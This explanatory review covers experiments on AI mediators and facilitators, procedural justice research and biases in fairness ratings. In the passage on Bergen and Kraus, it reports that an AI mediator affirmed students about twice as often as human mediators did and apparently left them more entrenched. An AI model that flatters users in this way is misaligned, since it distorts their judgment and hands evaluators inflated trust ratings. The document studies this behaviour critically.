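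The researchers also estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statements. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a simplified scale where the majority's average opinion is +1 and the minority's is −1, a weight of 0.29 places a statement at 0.71 − 0.29 = +0.42, and a weight of 0.36 places it at 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28, so both are still closer to the majority's opinion.

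Whether this is fair depends on the standard. If each side's influence should be proportional to its size, the first statements were almost exactly right and the revised ones gave the minority slightly too much weight. If a statement of common ground should sit halfway between the two sides, the minority should have a weight of 0.5, and both versions gave it much less.

The researchers acknowledge that the measure is rough. Common ground often involves an idea that was in nobody's opinion. In one session on compulsory voting, the winning statement recommended that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. An embedding will place that statement somewhere between yes and no, but its position is weak evidence of whose view it represents. A vague statement could have the same position as a careful account of a disagreement, or as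 a statement that sets out the minority's reasons at length and then rejects them, as the speed-limit draft did. The weights are also averages, so a group whose minority got 0 and another whose minority got 0.58 would together produce a perfect 0.29.

### Revised statements and changed minds

Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones. Tessler and colleagues report that this increase remained when they controlled for the extra time and effort. Without that control, the increase might be partly explained by effort justification, the tendency to value something more after working for it, because participants had just spent several minutes writing critiques.

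Revision raised both participants' approval and the weight of minority opinions in the text. This is the study's best evidence for trusting the participants, because if approval had nothing to do with how a statement treats dissenters, there would be no particular reason for the two to rise together. But revision also changes many other things, including clarity, and both increases are averages. The evidence would be more convincing if approval had risen most in the groups where the minority's weight rose most, particularly among the minority members of those groups.

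Groups were also less divided on the questions after a session than before it, and opinion tended to shift towards the side that had started with a majority. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way. The researchers checked whether biased statements had shifted opinion in the direction of the bias and found no statistical relationship.

A shift towards the majority could be healthy, since the majority has more members to supply reasons and some of those reasons may be good. It could also happen because a dissenter got tired of dissenting. An endorsement score cannot separate the two, because people give it after their views have moved, and someone who was persuaded might give the same score of 6 as someone who gave up.

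The compulsory-voting session also shows how average ratings can omit people who drop out. Four of the five participants converged on the view that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part by the second round. *Habermas Machine* gives no reason, and it may have been just a bad internet connection. But if four people score a statement 6 and the fifth would have scored it 1, losing the fifth score raises the mean from 5 to 6. A process that drives dissenters away could therefore appear to satisfy people better, so researchers should report who left and what they thought before leaving.

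### Should agreement be the goal?

Some critics object more to the system's purpose than to the measurements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises two of them. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation. On this reading, Habermas thought that people need some shared understanding before a discussion and the freedom to speak for themselves during it, but he did not think they should organise it to end in agreement. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of optimisation target, training data and voting rule already builds in a view of what deliberation should achieve.

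If Volpe is right, participants could sometimes endorse a worse statement more strongly than a better one. For example, a group might begin with a muddled argument about compulsory voting and end with a clear one, in which both sides understand that they disagree about whether voting is a duty. An accurate statement of that disagreement might get lukewarm scores from everyone. A pleasant statement about encouraging turnout would probably score higher, although it avoids the disagreement.

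The designers defend finding common ground as a step towards collective action, and a council facing a deadline cannot simply record a disagreement. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues added that the system's main promise is quick, fair and scalable deliberation, not better mediation than humans can provide. They said they deliberately set aside the quality of the information and arguments to concentrate on combining opinions fairly. But they also left aside which principles of fairness are essential. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but it means that somebody must still supply a standard before calling the system fair.

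*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Users of the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. Its designers say this frees people from the pressure to please and may make them franker, but they concede that it also gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. A group might endorse a policy in principle and then fail to carry it out because its members do not trust each other. The designers treat this as an open empirical question, and scores from a 15-minute session cannot answer it.

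In a letter to *Science*, which MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements or how its designers tuned the models. Such trust could raise ratings even if the text were no better.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes keeping endorsement but making it only one part of the score. A system would choose the statement s that maximises

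α·Endorse(s) + β·Coverage(s) + γ·Diversity(s) − δ·Erasure(s).

Coverage is high when the statement includes something similar to each cluster of opinion. Diversity measures the same thing for minority clusters, with more weight on the ones that matter most. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Organisers and participants would agree on limits for the four weights before the discussion, and every statement would need a line listing the remaining value conflicts.

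This design is untested, and its similarity measures rely on embeddings, which have the weaknesses already described. Its most promising element may be a simpler check, in which the system redrafts the statement without one person's contribution and compares the two versions to see whether that contribution made a difference. Bakker and colleagues did much the same when they secretly omitted contributions, but they looked for the difference in people's ratings instead of in the text.

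### Facilitators in live discussions

In later experiments, an AI system joined conversations between participants. The largest, reported in Google DeepMind's *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 participants in groups of three, who together decided how to split a real budget of $7,200 among nine charities. In each round, participants divided a sum among three of the charities on their own, discussed it in a five-minute text chat, and then divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations.

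In the second of its two studies, with 675 people, every group tried three kinds of round: one with no facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. When participants chose their favourite, they clearly preferred an AI facilitator to none. Agreement within groups did not rise significantly, but it had little room to rise because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

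In 90 comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 about the other one, participants praised the AI for including everyone. The researchers compared these comments with the variance in the number of messages each of the three members sent, which would be zero if everyone sent the same number. It was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the other facilitator, so neither made participation noticeably more equal. The three members together also sent about one message fewer per round when an AI was present. The researchers call this mismatch between the praise and actual participation an "illusion of inclusion".

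That may be too harsh, because counting messages is a narrow way to measure inclusion. A quiet member might send two messages with or without a facilitator but get more responses with one, and would then be right to feel more included. The researchers recommend that future studies also measure influence and whether others take up a person's ideas. The finding does rule out one reading of the comments, that the AI got quiet people to say more.

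The change in how participants split the money is more worrying. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-detecting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators kept restating splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, and so made the unusual ones seem like natural starting points.

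The relevant standard is neutrality, meaning that a facilitator should not affect which charity benefits. The facilitators failed it for this charity, although the analysis was exploratory. The result does not show that the charity got less than its fair share, because no allocation here is the correct one. Participants could hardly have noticed the effect, since each group discussed a given charity only once, under one kind of facilitation, and could not see what it would have given otherwise. The effect appears only in a comparison of many groups, so no individual rating could reveal it.

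### Disputes and preparation for them

Hale and Gratch measured how disputes unfolded rather than relying on fairness ratings. Their 164 human sellers argued with an AI buyer over the basketball jersey, with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue. The seller or the buyer walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with the human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator stepped in, but not after a human mediator did, according to a language model that labelled the emotions.

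The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. Sellers earned more points with the AI than with a human when the two sides cared about different things and so had more to gain from trade-offs. The two sides' combined points showed the same pattern, but it just missed statistical significance.

Points are more objective than ratings, but a higher total is not necessarily fairer. The comparison below of a partial refund with the full refund uses the preferences from the earlier example.

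| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 73 | 30 | 103 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 45 | 50 | 94 |

A mediator aiming for the highest total would recommend the full refund, while one aiming for equal points would recommend the partial refund. Using points instead of ratings therefore still requires choosing a standard of distributive fairness.

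In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied an earlier stage, in which a mediator talks privately with one party to prepare them. Thirty-eight students imagined a quarrel with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes with an AI mediator, and 18 with a professional human mediator. Trust in the mediator rose about as much with the AI as with the human (0.67 and 0.64 points on a 5-point scale), as did confidence in a good outcome for everyone (0.80 and 0.73).

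The AI's conversations with students differed from the human mediators'. About 37% of the AI's messages affirmed the students, for example by telling them that their position was reasonable, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. Students also rated how important each issue was to them before and after mediation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with a human. Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that students had become more entrenched with the AI and more flexible with a human.

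This reading is plausible but not certain. A good mediator could help a student realize, on reflection, that quiet hours are essential. The roommates were fictional and no negotiation took place, so it is unknown whether the firmer students would have reached worse or less fair agreements. But students who gave similar trust ratings were clearly affected in different ways.

Bergen and Kraus then instructed the AI to affirm less and to challenge vague answers, and tested it with 22 new students. The share of affirming messages fell to 17%. Confidence in negotiating still rose significantly, but trust rose by only 0.41, which was not statistically significant. With so few students and no direct comparison between the versions, the smaller rise in trust may not reflect a real difference. If the difference is real, anyone choosing between the two versions by trust ratings would pick the one that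 affirms more.

### A lone dissenter

The people whose ratings matter most for representational fairness are often the easiest for a group to ignore. To study such people, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Different briefings led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, for example in choosing a new team leader. The researchers told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, but paid everyone the same amount.

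Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI argued against whatever the majority seemed to favour. In the other half it did this too, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The private channel was meant to let juniors disagree without risk, and the seniors did not know about it.

The juniors' average results were as follows, with all ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

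| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Rated the process well overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Rated the AI as fair | – | 5.58 | 4.00 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors rated the AI with the private channel as less fair than the one that never passed on anything they wrote. The private channel should have been fairer by a simple standard of voice, because it gave juniors an extra way to put their case. They did type more with it, although that difference was no longer significant under a stricter statistical test.

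The interviews suggest that the juniors' low ratings were accurate. One senior said of the AI, "I just kind of ignored it", and another explained that its words carried less weight because it was not a person. A junior who had expected the AI to win more recognition for an opinion felt intimidated when it did not. The seniors felt free to dismiss a colleague's objection when it came through the AI. The juniors could see this happening, and their ratings reflected a failure that could not be detected by counting characters.

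The high scores for the AI that only made counterarguments are harder to interpret. Juniors in those groups were more satisfied with the decision (5.08) than juniors with the private channel (3.25). But decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time across the experiment, and Lee and colleagues found that the counterarguments left decisions largely unchanged, so they did not give juniors much more say over the result. One junior was glad not to be the only one who stood out, which is a real benefit and may even make the discussion fairer by the standard that people should be able to disagree without being isolated.

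Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so two or three unusual sessions could have shifted these averages considerably. A larger study could use groups with several juniors and tell the seniors that some of the AI's messages came from a colleague, without saying which one. If the seniors took the messages seriously, researchers could check whether fairness ratings rose only when decisions changed, or as soon as somebody replied to the juniors.

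## Experiments on procedure: why being heard raises fairness ratings

The juniors who could message the AI privately had an extra way to speak, but they rated it as less fair. This is unusual, because most experiments since the 1970s have found that voice, the chance to state one's case, makes people rate a procedure as fairer, and often its result too. Psychologists call this field procedural justice research, though it mostly studies how fair a procedure seems to the people who go through it.

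*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, starts with a court reform that went wrong. In the 1980s, New Jersey began sending car-accident lawsuits worth up to $15,000 to a short, non-binding arbitration hearing. Officials expected to save time by keeping cases away from trial, but few of these cases had ever gone to trial. The hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%, and cases took longer than before. In surveys, the reason litigants gave most often was that they wanted to tell their side of the story, which both plaintiffs and defendants rated as more important than winning or saving money.

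These litigants accepted a delay to get a hearing, so they wanted to be heard and were not just being polite on a questionnaire. Their choice does not show whether the arbitrators' awards were fairer than the settlements they replaced.

### Control over the case, or standing in the group

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started this research in the 1970s. They sorted procedures by who has process control (influence over how each side presents its evidence and arguments) and who has decision control (influence over the outcome).

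| Procedure | Process control | Decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | Shared with the mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | The judge |
| Inquisitorial investigation | The investigator | The investigator |

An AI mediator that drafts a text from people's opinions takes over much of the process control, because it decides how to present each person's case. Participants keep decision control only if rejecting the text has an effect.

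Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and several ways of resolving them, described without words like "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority considered the adversarial procedure the fairest. According to MacCoun, later studies found the same in European countries with inquisitorial courts. But Thibaut and Walker also found in experiments that the adversarial procedure gave decision-makers a more slanted selection of the available facts than the inquisitorial one. The procedure that people called fairest therefore did worse by the standard that a decision should rest on a balanced picture of the facts. The students may still have had a good reason for their choice, since a party who presents their own case does not have to trust an investigator.

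Thibaut and Walker thought that people want process control because it improves their chances of a fair result. If that were the whole explanation, people would see no value in speaking when it could not affect the result.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation in the 1980s. They argued that people depend on groups that could neglect or exclude them, so they look for signs of their standing in how authorities treat them. The signs they look for are neutrality, trustworthy motives and respect. A defendant whom the judge keeps interrupting will take it as a sign of low standing, even if they win the case.

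Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) tested this explanation in two studies. In one, American and Japanese students rated ways of resolving an imaginary dispute, some with a third party and some without. In both, voice appeared to raise fairness ratings through these signs of standing, such as trust in the other person's goodwill. This kind of analysis relies on correlations between ratings, so it cannot rule out that people first judged a procedure fair and then inferred goodwill from it.

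MacCoun also reviews evidence that control alone does not easily explain. For example, procedure matters more to people who identify strongly with the group in question, and it usually matters more when the authority belongs to their own group. This makes it uncertain how the theory applies to AI mediators. A language model does not belong to anyone's community, so participants may learn little about their standing from being understood by one. But they might also take a careful summary as a sign of respect from the council or company that set up the process.

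### The fair process effect

Considering a procedure fair makes people more willing to accept its result, and often more willing to call that result fair. Researchers call this the fair process effect. One of MacCoun's examples is arbitration in federal district courts in nine American states, where litigants could reject the award and go to trial. Their decision to accept was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

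Across 45 studies, Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found that procedure typically matters most when people dislike the result. This could make bad compromises harder to identify from ratings, because a pleasant procedure may raise the score of a poor text more than that of a good one, narrowing the gap between them.

The effect has limits. In experiments by Linda Skitka and a colleague, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair no matter how good the trial had been. Lind and Kees van den Bos proposed that people use the procedure as a substitute for information they lack. In their experiments, voice mattered less when participants knew what others had received, when they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, or when they learned the result before hearing about the procedure.

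If Bakker and colleagues had asked their participants whether the group statements were fair, the participants would probably have relied heavily on how the system had treated them personally, since they could not see one another's opinions.

### Speaking after the decision

In an experiment published in 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether voice raises fairness ratings even when it cannot change the decision. As MacCoun describes it, the experimenter set how much work students had to do on a task. The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of three procedures.

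- No voice: students had no opportunity to say what a reasonable workload would be.
- Voice before the decision: the experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative, asked for opinions, and then announced an easier schedule, closer to what the students wanted.
- Voice after the decision: the experimenter announced the schedule, said that it was final, invited comments anyway, listened, and calmly repeated the decision.

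Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, but still significantly higher ones than students with no voice. They also felt they had more control, although the experimenter had just told them their comments would change nothing.

The comparison between students who spoke after the decision and those who didn't speak at all is more informative, because neither group could influence the decision. The higher ratings from students who spoke beforehand are harder to interpret because those students also got an easier schedule. They may have been responding to their influence, to the timing or to having less work.

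Lind and Tyler's theory can explain why students valued voice without influence, which Thibaut and Walker's cannot easily do. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) provides further evidence for Lind and Tyler's theory. In two experiments, people appraised their own written work after researchers had promised them different amounts of influence over its evaluation. Those who felt that the evaluators appreciated their input gave higher justice ratings. The researchers randomized the promises but not the feeling of appreciation, so part of the link could exist because perceived fairness made people feel appreciated.

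### When voice lowers ratings

Having a say can also make people less satisfied. In a 1979 experiment on unequal rewards, Robert Folger and colleagues found that people who had stated their opinion and then learned that a peer also thought the division unfair were less satisfied than people who had never had a say. Folger called this the frustration effect.

The two effects are compatible. Someone who was never asked can suppose that the decision-maker did not know about their objection, whereas someone who was asked knows it was heard and set aside. Being overruled is easier to accept when it happens once and comes from a courteous stranger than when it happens repeatedly or after a colleague has confirmed that the objection was good. The students in the 1990 experiment had one brief exchange with a polite experimenter. The juniors with the private channel watched a group dismiss their arguments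 during a live discussion, so their low ratings look more like frustration.

Systems that keep participants apart therefore make frustration less likely. Suppose three of five people tell an AI mediator that a draft on speed limits ignores cyclists, and the revised draft still does. Each of them may assume that nobody else raised the point. If they could read one another's critiques, all three would know that the system had passed over a majority's complaint, and their ratings of the same text might fall sharply.

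### A double-edged effect

MacCoun argues that the desire for voice and dignity makes cooperation possible among people with conflicting interests, but also leaves them open to exploitation. An authority can give people a respectful hearing with little effort, and they may then put up with a poor result.

He describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers agreed on terms without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client might refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, brought her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and let her tell her story. She then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal. The executive hoped that fewer customers would then contest their claims.

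These are anecdotes, and the plaintiff's settlement may have been a good one. *How do people react to negative procedures* (2005) provides experimental evidence of a related danger. In one experiment, some participants learned that the experimenter was biased in favour of someone else. This made their reactions more negative only if they had also been denied a chance to speak, even though a biased experimenter violates the standard of neutrality either way.

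The usual reply is that being heard is part of fairness, whatever its effect on the result. The tenant in the deposit dispute may want the landlord to listen to what a winter without heating was like, even after they have agreed on the money. If the landlord listens properly, the tenant has received something they were owed. On this view, the students who spoke after the decision were right to call their procedure fairer, because letting them speak showed them more respect than not letting them speak. Lind and Tyler's evidence also suggests that people value being heard for its own sake, so an outsider who dismisses it as a trick is replacing the participants' standard with their own.

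This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only results matter, but it does not cover the students' feeling of control. Speaking after the decision was better than not speaking by the standard that people should receive a respectful hearing, but no better by the standard that they should be able to influence decisions about them. A single question about whether the procedure was fair mixes these two standards, so a high score could come from either.

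MacCoun suggests investigating the problem by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works, which doesn't require first deciding what is just. If participants think their comments changed a decision and the comments had no effect, they are mistaken under any theory of fairness. The questions still need careful wording, because some students may have understood "control" as control over what they got to say.

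The timing of the question matters too. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found that people cared mostly about getting a good result when they judged procedures before knowing the outcome, and mostly about how they had been treated when they judged them afterwards. MacCoun points out that people overestimate how selfish they are, so the earlier answers may be mistaken, rather than the later ones being rationalisation.

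### When an algorithm divides the goods

Voice experiments show that people can rate a procedure highly even when it gives them no influence. Studies of algorithmic division look at the reverse, when people rate a result lower even though it meets a mathematical standard of fairness.

Spliddit, a free website built at Carnegie Mellon University, divides rent, chores and goods between people who enter their preferences as numbers. For goods, one of its guarantees is envy-freeness, meaning that, by the numbers people entered, nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. This leaves a lot open. Suppose Ann and Ben each spread 1,000 points over four snacks.

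| | Chocolate | Crisps | Popcorn | Sweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If Ann gets the chocolate and Ben gets the other three snacks, Ann has 700 points and Ben has 900. If Ann gets the crisps as well, she has 800 points and Ben has 600. Neither wants to swap under either split. A rule that maximises the product of their points chooses the first split, because its product is 630,000 and the second's is 480,000. Ann might reasonably object that two snacks each would have been fairer.

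In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) had 55 people in 20 groups use Spliddit to divide things such as snacks or the rent of an imaginary flat. On a 7-point scale, the average fairness rating was 5.04 for a person's own share and 4.95 for the group's division. But 30% rated their own share 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's division 4 or lower. Some of these people may have been neutral rather than dissatisfied, since 4 is the midpoint.

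Many participants applied another standard. Most thought an even distribution was essential, and one who had received more than the others called this nice "but it's also not fair", a rating that self-interest cannot explain. Others had entered numbers that misrepresented what they wanted, because they found it hard to put a number on their dislike of dusting or were trying to outwit the system. The mathematical guarantees assume accurate preferences, so some low ratings may have been correct, given to splits that were not envy-free by people's real preferences.

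In a second experiment, 103 people divided real kitchen chores and then did them. Some groups used the Spliddit algorithm, and others had up to ten minutes to talk. People rated their own share at 6 on average after a discussion and 4.76 after using the algorithm, and discussion also led them to rate the group's overall division as fairer. In interviews, people explained that they had agreed to their tasks. One participant who admitted getting "the short end of the stick" still considered it fair because they had volunteered.

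Voluntary agreement is also a standard of fairness, and discussion arguably met it better. But discussion got higher ratings for the group's division mainly from people who said they tend to lead and influence groups. Those who described themselves as less influential rated the two methods about equally. One person who took charge of a discussion recalled getting to pick tasks first. Lee and Baykal compared how fair the divisions seemed, not how evenly each method spread the work, so the leaders may have rated discussion higher because it suited them.

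### Explanations and the chance to change the result

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether explaining Spliddit's decisions would raise fairness ratings. Seventy-one people in 23 groups used Spliddit to divide food that they could keep. They rated the split after seeing only the result, again after an explanation, and a third time after a chance to change it. The explanation described the algorithm and then showed a table of everyone's preferences and points.

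The table raised some ratings and lowered others. Some people had felt sorry for a group member with unpopular snacks, and raised their ratings when they learned that this person wanted them. Others had been satisfied, but lowered their ratings when they saw that someone had received only a third as many points as the rest. Both reactions make sense by the standard of equal points, so in these cases the explanation made the ratings better informed. It also led twelve participants to conclude that a bad result would be the fault of whoever had entered the numbers, not of the algorithm.

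Letting groups change the result had a more uniform effect. Only 22% of groups altered the split, but all of them considered it fair afterwards. These groups resemble the students who were content to speak after the decision, except that the groups could change the outcome. Seventeen participants reported trying alternatives and realising that the original might be the best available. They had learned something relevant about the split, so a higher rating was reasonable.

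The design cannot separate that learning from the pleasure of taking part, because every group went through the stages in the same order and the last stage included a conversation. Many participants said the conversation made things feel fairer. The displayed points could also discourage generous concessions. In one group, a person wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, but a third member objected that this would lower the giver's total, and the group kept the split as it was. An AI mediator that shows predicted endorsement scores might have a similar effect.

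*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) showed 58 people explanations of varying length for loan refusals by a computer model. Those who saw only the applicant's details rated procedural fairness at 3.28 out of 5. Adding a ranking of which details mattered most gave 3.40, and adding examples of changes that would have led to approval gave 3.91. The researchers urge caution because this was a small pilot, and the effect weakened when they controlled for participants' gender.

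The same model made all the refusals, so its fairness did not change with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations may have removed unfounded worries, for instance by showing that gender counted least of all the factors. They may also have made people feel better treated without helping them judge the model. The pilot cannot distinguish these possibilities because it had no unfair model for comparison.

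Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions*, propose that an explanation works if it raises fairness ratings when, and only when, the system is fair. If people with no explanation rate a fair lender and a discriminatory one at 3.4 each, an explanation that raises both ratings to 3.9 only reassures them. An explanation that raises the fair lender's rating to 3.9 and lowers the discriminatory lender's to 2.8 helps them tell the two apart. Schoeffer and Kuehl outlined such an experiment but did not report results. The table of points in the Spliddit study passes an informal version of this test, because it lowered some people's ratings when it revealed an uneven split.

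Explanations can also change which standard people apply. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems for two racial groups. When participants weren't told how accurate separate models were for each group, they preferred a system that was equally accurate for both. When they learned that the separate models differed in accuracy, for example 88% for one group and 78% for the other, they tended to rate a system as fairer if it kept that gap. The paper is inconsistent about the role of training data. Its abstract reports that people were more accepting of gaps that matched an imbalance in the data, but its introduction reports that they were less accepting when they blamed imbalanced data. Either result would mean that whoever writes the explanation can influence the rating.

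General conclusions are difficult to draw from this research. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that researchers meant different things by procedural fairness. Some computer scientists asked only whether an algorithm used acceptable information about people, while social scientists often included consistency and the chance to have a decision revoked. Almost all the data came from Western democracies, and 23 of the studies took place in the United States.

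### Critiques before the final draft

An AI mediator that invites critiques before its final draft, as the Habermas Machine does, could raise ratings in two ways. The critiques may improve the text, and people may like being asked. Bakker and colleagues gave everyone in their experiment the same chance to speak but secretly withheld some people's opinions from the model. Those people agreed a little less with the drafts, which is some evidence that using people's opinions matters apart from asking for them.

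That experiment cannot show how much the invitation to critique contributes, because everyone received one. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to three conditions. Some groups would write no critiques but still receive a redraft, some would write critiques that the system discarded before redrafting, and the rest would write critiques that the system used. Suppose the average endorsement scores were 5.0 with no critiques, 5.4 with discarded critiques and 5.7 with used critiques. Writing a critique would then account for 0.4 of the 0.7-point rise, and the system's use of it for the other 0.3. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that some critiques had been secretly discarded, and a public body should never run a real consultation this way.

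An invitation to comment probably means less when it comes from an AI. An hour that a judge spends listening to someone is some evidence of respect, because the judge could have spent it on something else. A language model can thank thousands of people and paraphrase each of their comments in very little time, whether or not it changes the draft.

Ratings would be more informative if organisers first showed each person what the others wrote and which changes their own critique led to. Some would discover that their critique had changed nothing, and their ratings would probably fall. An organiser who wants high scores therefore has a reason to withhold this information, although the lower scores would be better evidence of whether the process met the standard of influence. The questionnaire could also ask people whether they had a proper chance to state their view and, separately, whether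 they think their critique changed the text. Researchers could then check the second answer against the drafts.

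## Experiments on rater bias: favourable results, flattery and AI labels

People who rate a process as fairer because it gave them a hearing may well be right. A higher rating is harder to defend when people give it because they won or because the mediator flattered them.

Such biases distort a comparison between two mediators only if they change the mediators' scores by different amounts, for instance because one mediator flatters people more. If everyone rates half a point too generously, an average fairness score of 5.5 should have been 5, but the gap between the mediators stays the same.

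### Winning and losing

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured how much a favourable result raises fairness ratings. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers there want the site's "Master" qualification because it gives them access to better-paid tasks. The researchers described an algorithm that supposedly awarded this qualification, and showed each worker one of two tables of its error rates. In one table, the rates were almost equal across groups, for example 6.4% for men and 6.3% for women. In the other, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and there were also large gaps by age and race. Workers had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. They then submitted their worker ID and were told whether they had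 passed or failed, which the researchers had secretly decided at random.

The analysis covered 579 workers. Those who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower on a 7-point scale than those who passed, while unequal error rates lowered ratings by only 0.41 points. Unequal error rates are direct evidence of unfairness if fairness means equal accuracy for all groups, but they affected ratings less than half as much as the worker's own result.

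Workers did not know that the results were random, so part of the drop in ratings may be reasonable. About three quarters of them expected to pass, and a good worker who fails has some reason to think that the algorithm makes mistakes. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed, and they had no such reason.

This bias cancels out of a comparison if both mediators leave the same share of people with a good result. Otherwise it can hide a real difference. If the two effects add up, an algorithm with unequal error rates that passes 80% of people would be rated about as fair as one with equal error rates that passes 40%. An AI mediator that usually sides with the majority could benefit in the same way, because most of its raters would be on the winning side. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people who did equally well, such as sellers who earned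 the same number of points under each mediator.

### The interviewer's face

Giving everyone the same result removes this bias, but other irrelevant things can still affect ratings. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 215 people in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, who each had a video interview of about three minutes for an imaginary customer-support job. The interviewer was a lifelike AI avatar, either black or white and either male or female. All four avatars used the same language model and voice settings, and all later delivered the same rejection.

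Participants then rated how fair the result was on a 5-point scale. The averages depended on whether the avatar resembled them.

| | Avatar of the same sex | Avatar of the other sex |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar of the same race | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Avatar of the other race | 2.64 | 2.90 |

People who shared only one characteristic with the avatar gave lower scores than people who shared both or neither. If people simply favoured their own group, those who shared neither should have given the lowest scores. Lau and colleagues suggest that a partial match makes people scrutinise more closely, but they tested several outcomes and this effect was only modestly significant (p = 0.03), so it may be due to chance.

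Participants who met an avatar of the other race agreed more that their ethnicity had influenced how the interviewer treated them (2.19, against 1.82 with an avatar of their own race). They were wrong about the rejection, which followed a script. But their suspicion was understandable, because an applicant can't see the script and people do face discrimination in real interviews.

Matching made no difference to trust in the interviewer, but participants rated trust before the rejection and fairness after it, so the study cannot show that trust is unaffected by such cues. If two AI mediators have different faces or names, those alone could cause a difference in their fairness ratings. Assigning the faces and names at random would fix that.

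### Two sides of one lawsuit

People's idea of a fair result depends on which side they are on, even before there is a result. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein showed this in a series of bargaining experiments with colleagues, which they reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Participants read the same documents from a real case, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers assigned one member of each pair to play the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each participant privately wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded.

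On average, the motorcyclists' idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher than the drivers'. Their guesses of the judge's award were about $14,500 higher, even though the researchers paid a bonus for accurate guesses. The guesses were private, so exaggerating them could lose participants money without helping them bargain. Participants therefore seem to have believed their own figures.

The bias probably arises while people read the evidence. In a later experiment, 28% of pairs who learned their roles before reading the documents failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them afterwards. Someone who already knows they are the motorcyclist presumably pays more attention to the driver's mistakes.

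This can make ratings too low as well as too high. If the motorcyclist considers $40,000 fair and the driver considers $22,000 fair, an AI mediator's proposal of $31,000 will look $9,000 too low to the motorcyclist and $9,000 too high to the driver. Both may rate it lower for that reason, even if $31,000 is what the law requires.

When there is one person on each side, their biases pull in opposite directions, so averaging their ratings removes some of the error. But if four people are on one side and one is on the other, the average leans towards the four. A comparison of two mediators can then be distorted even if the same people rate both, because their average rating will favour whichever proposal is closer to the larger side's idea of fairness.

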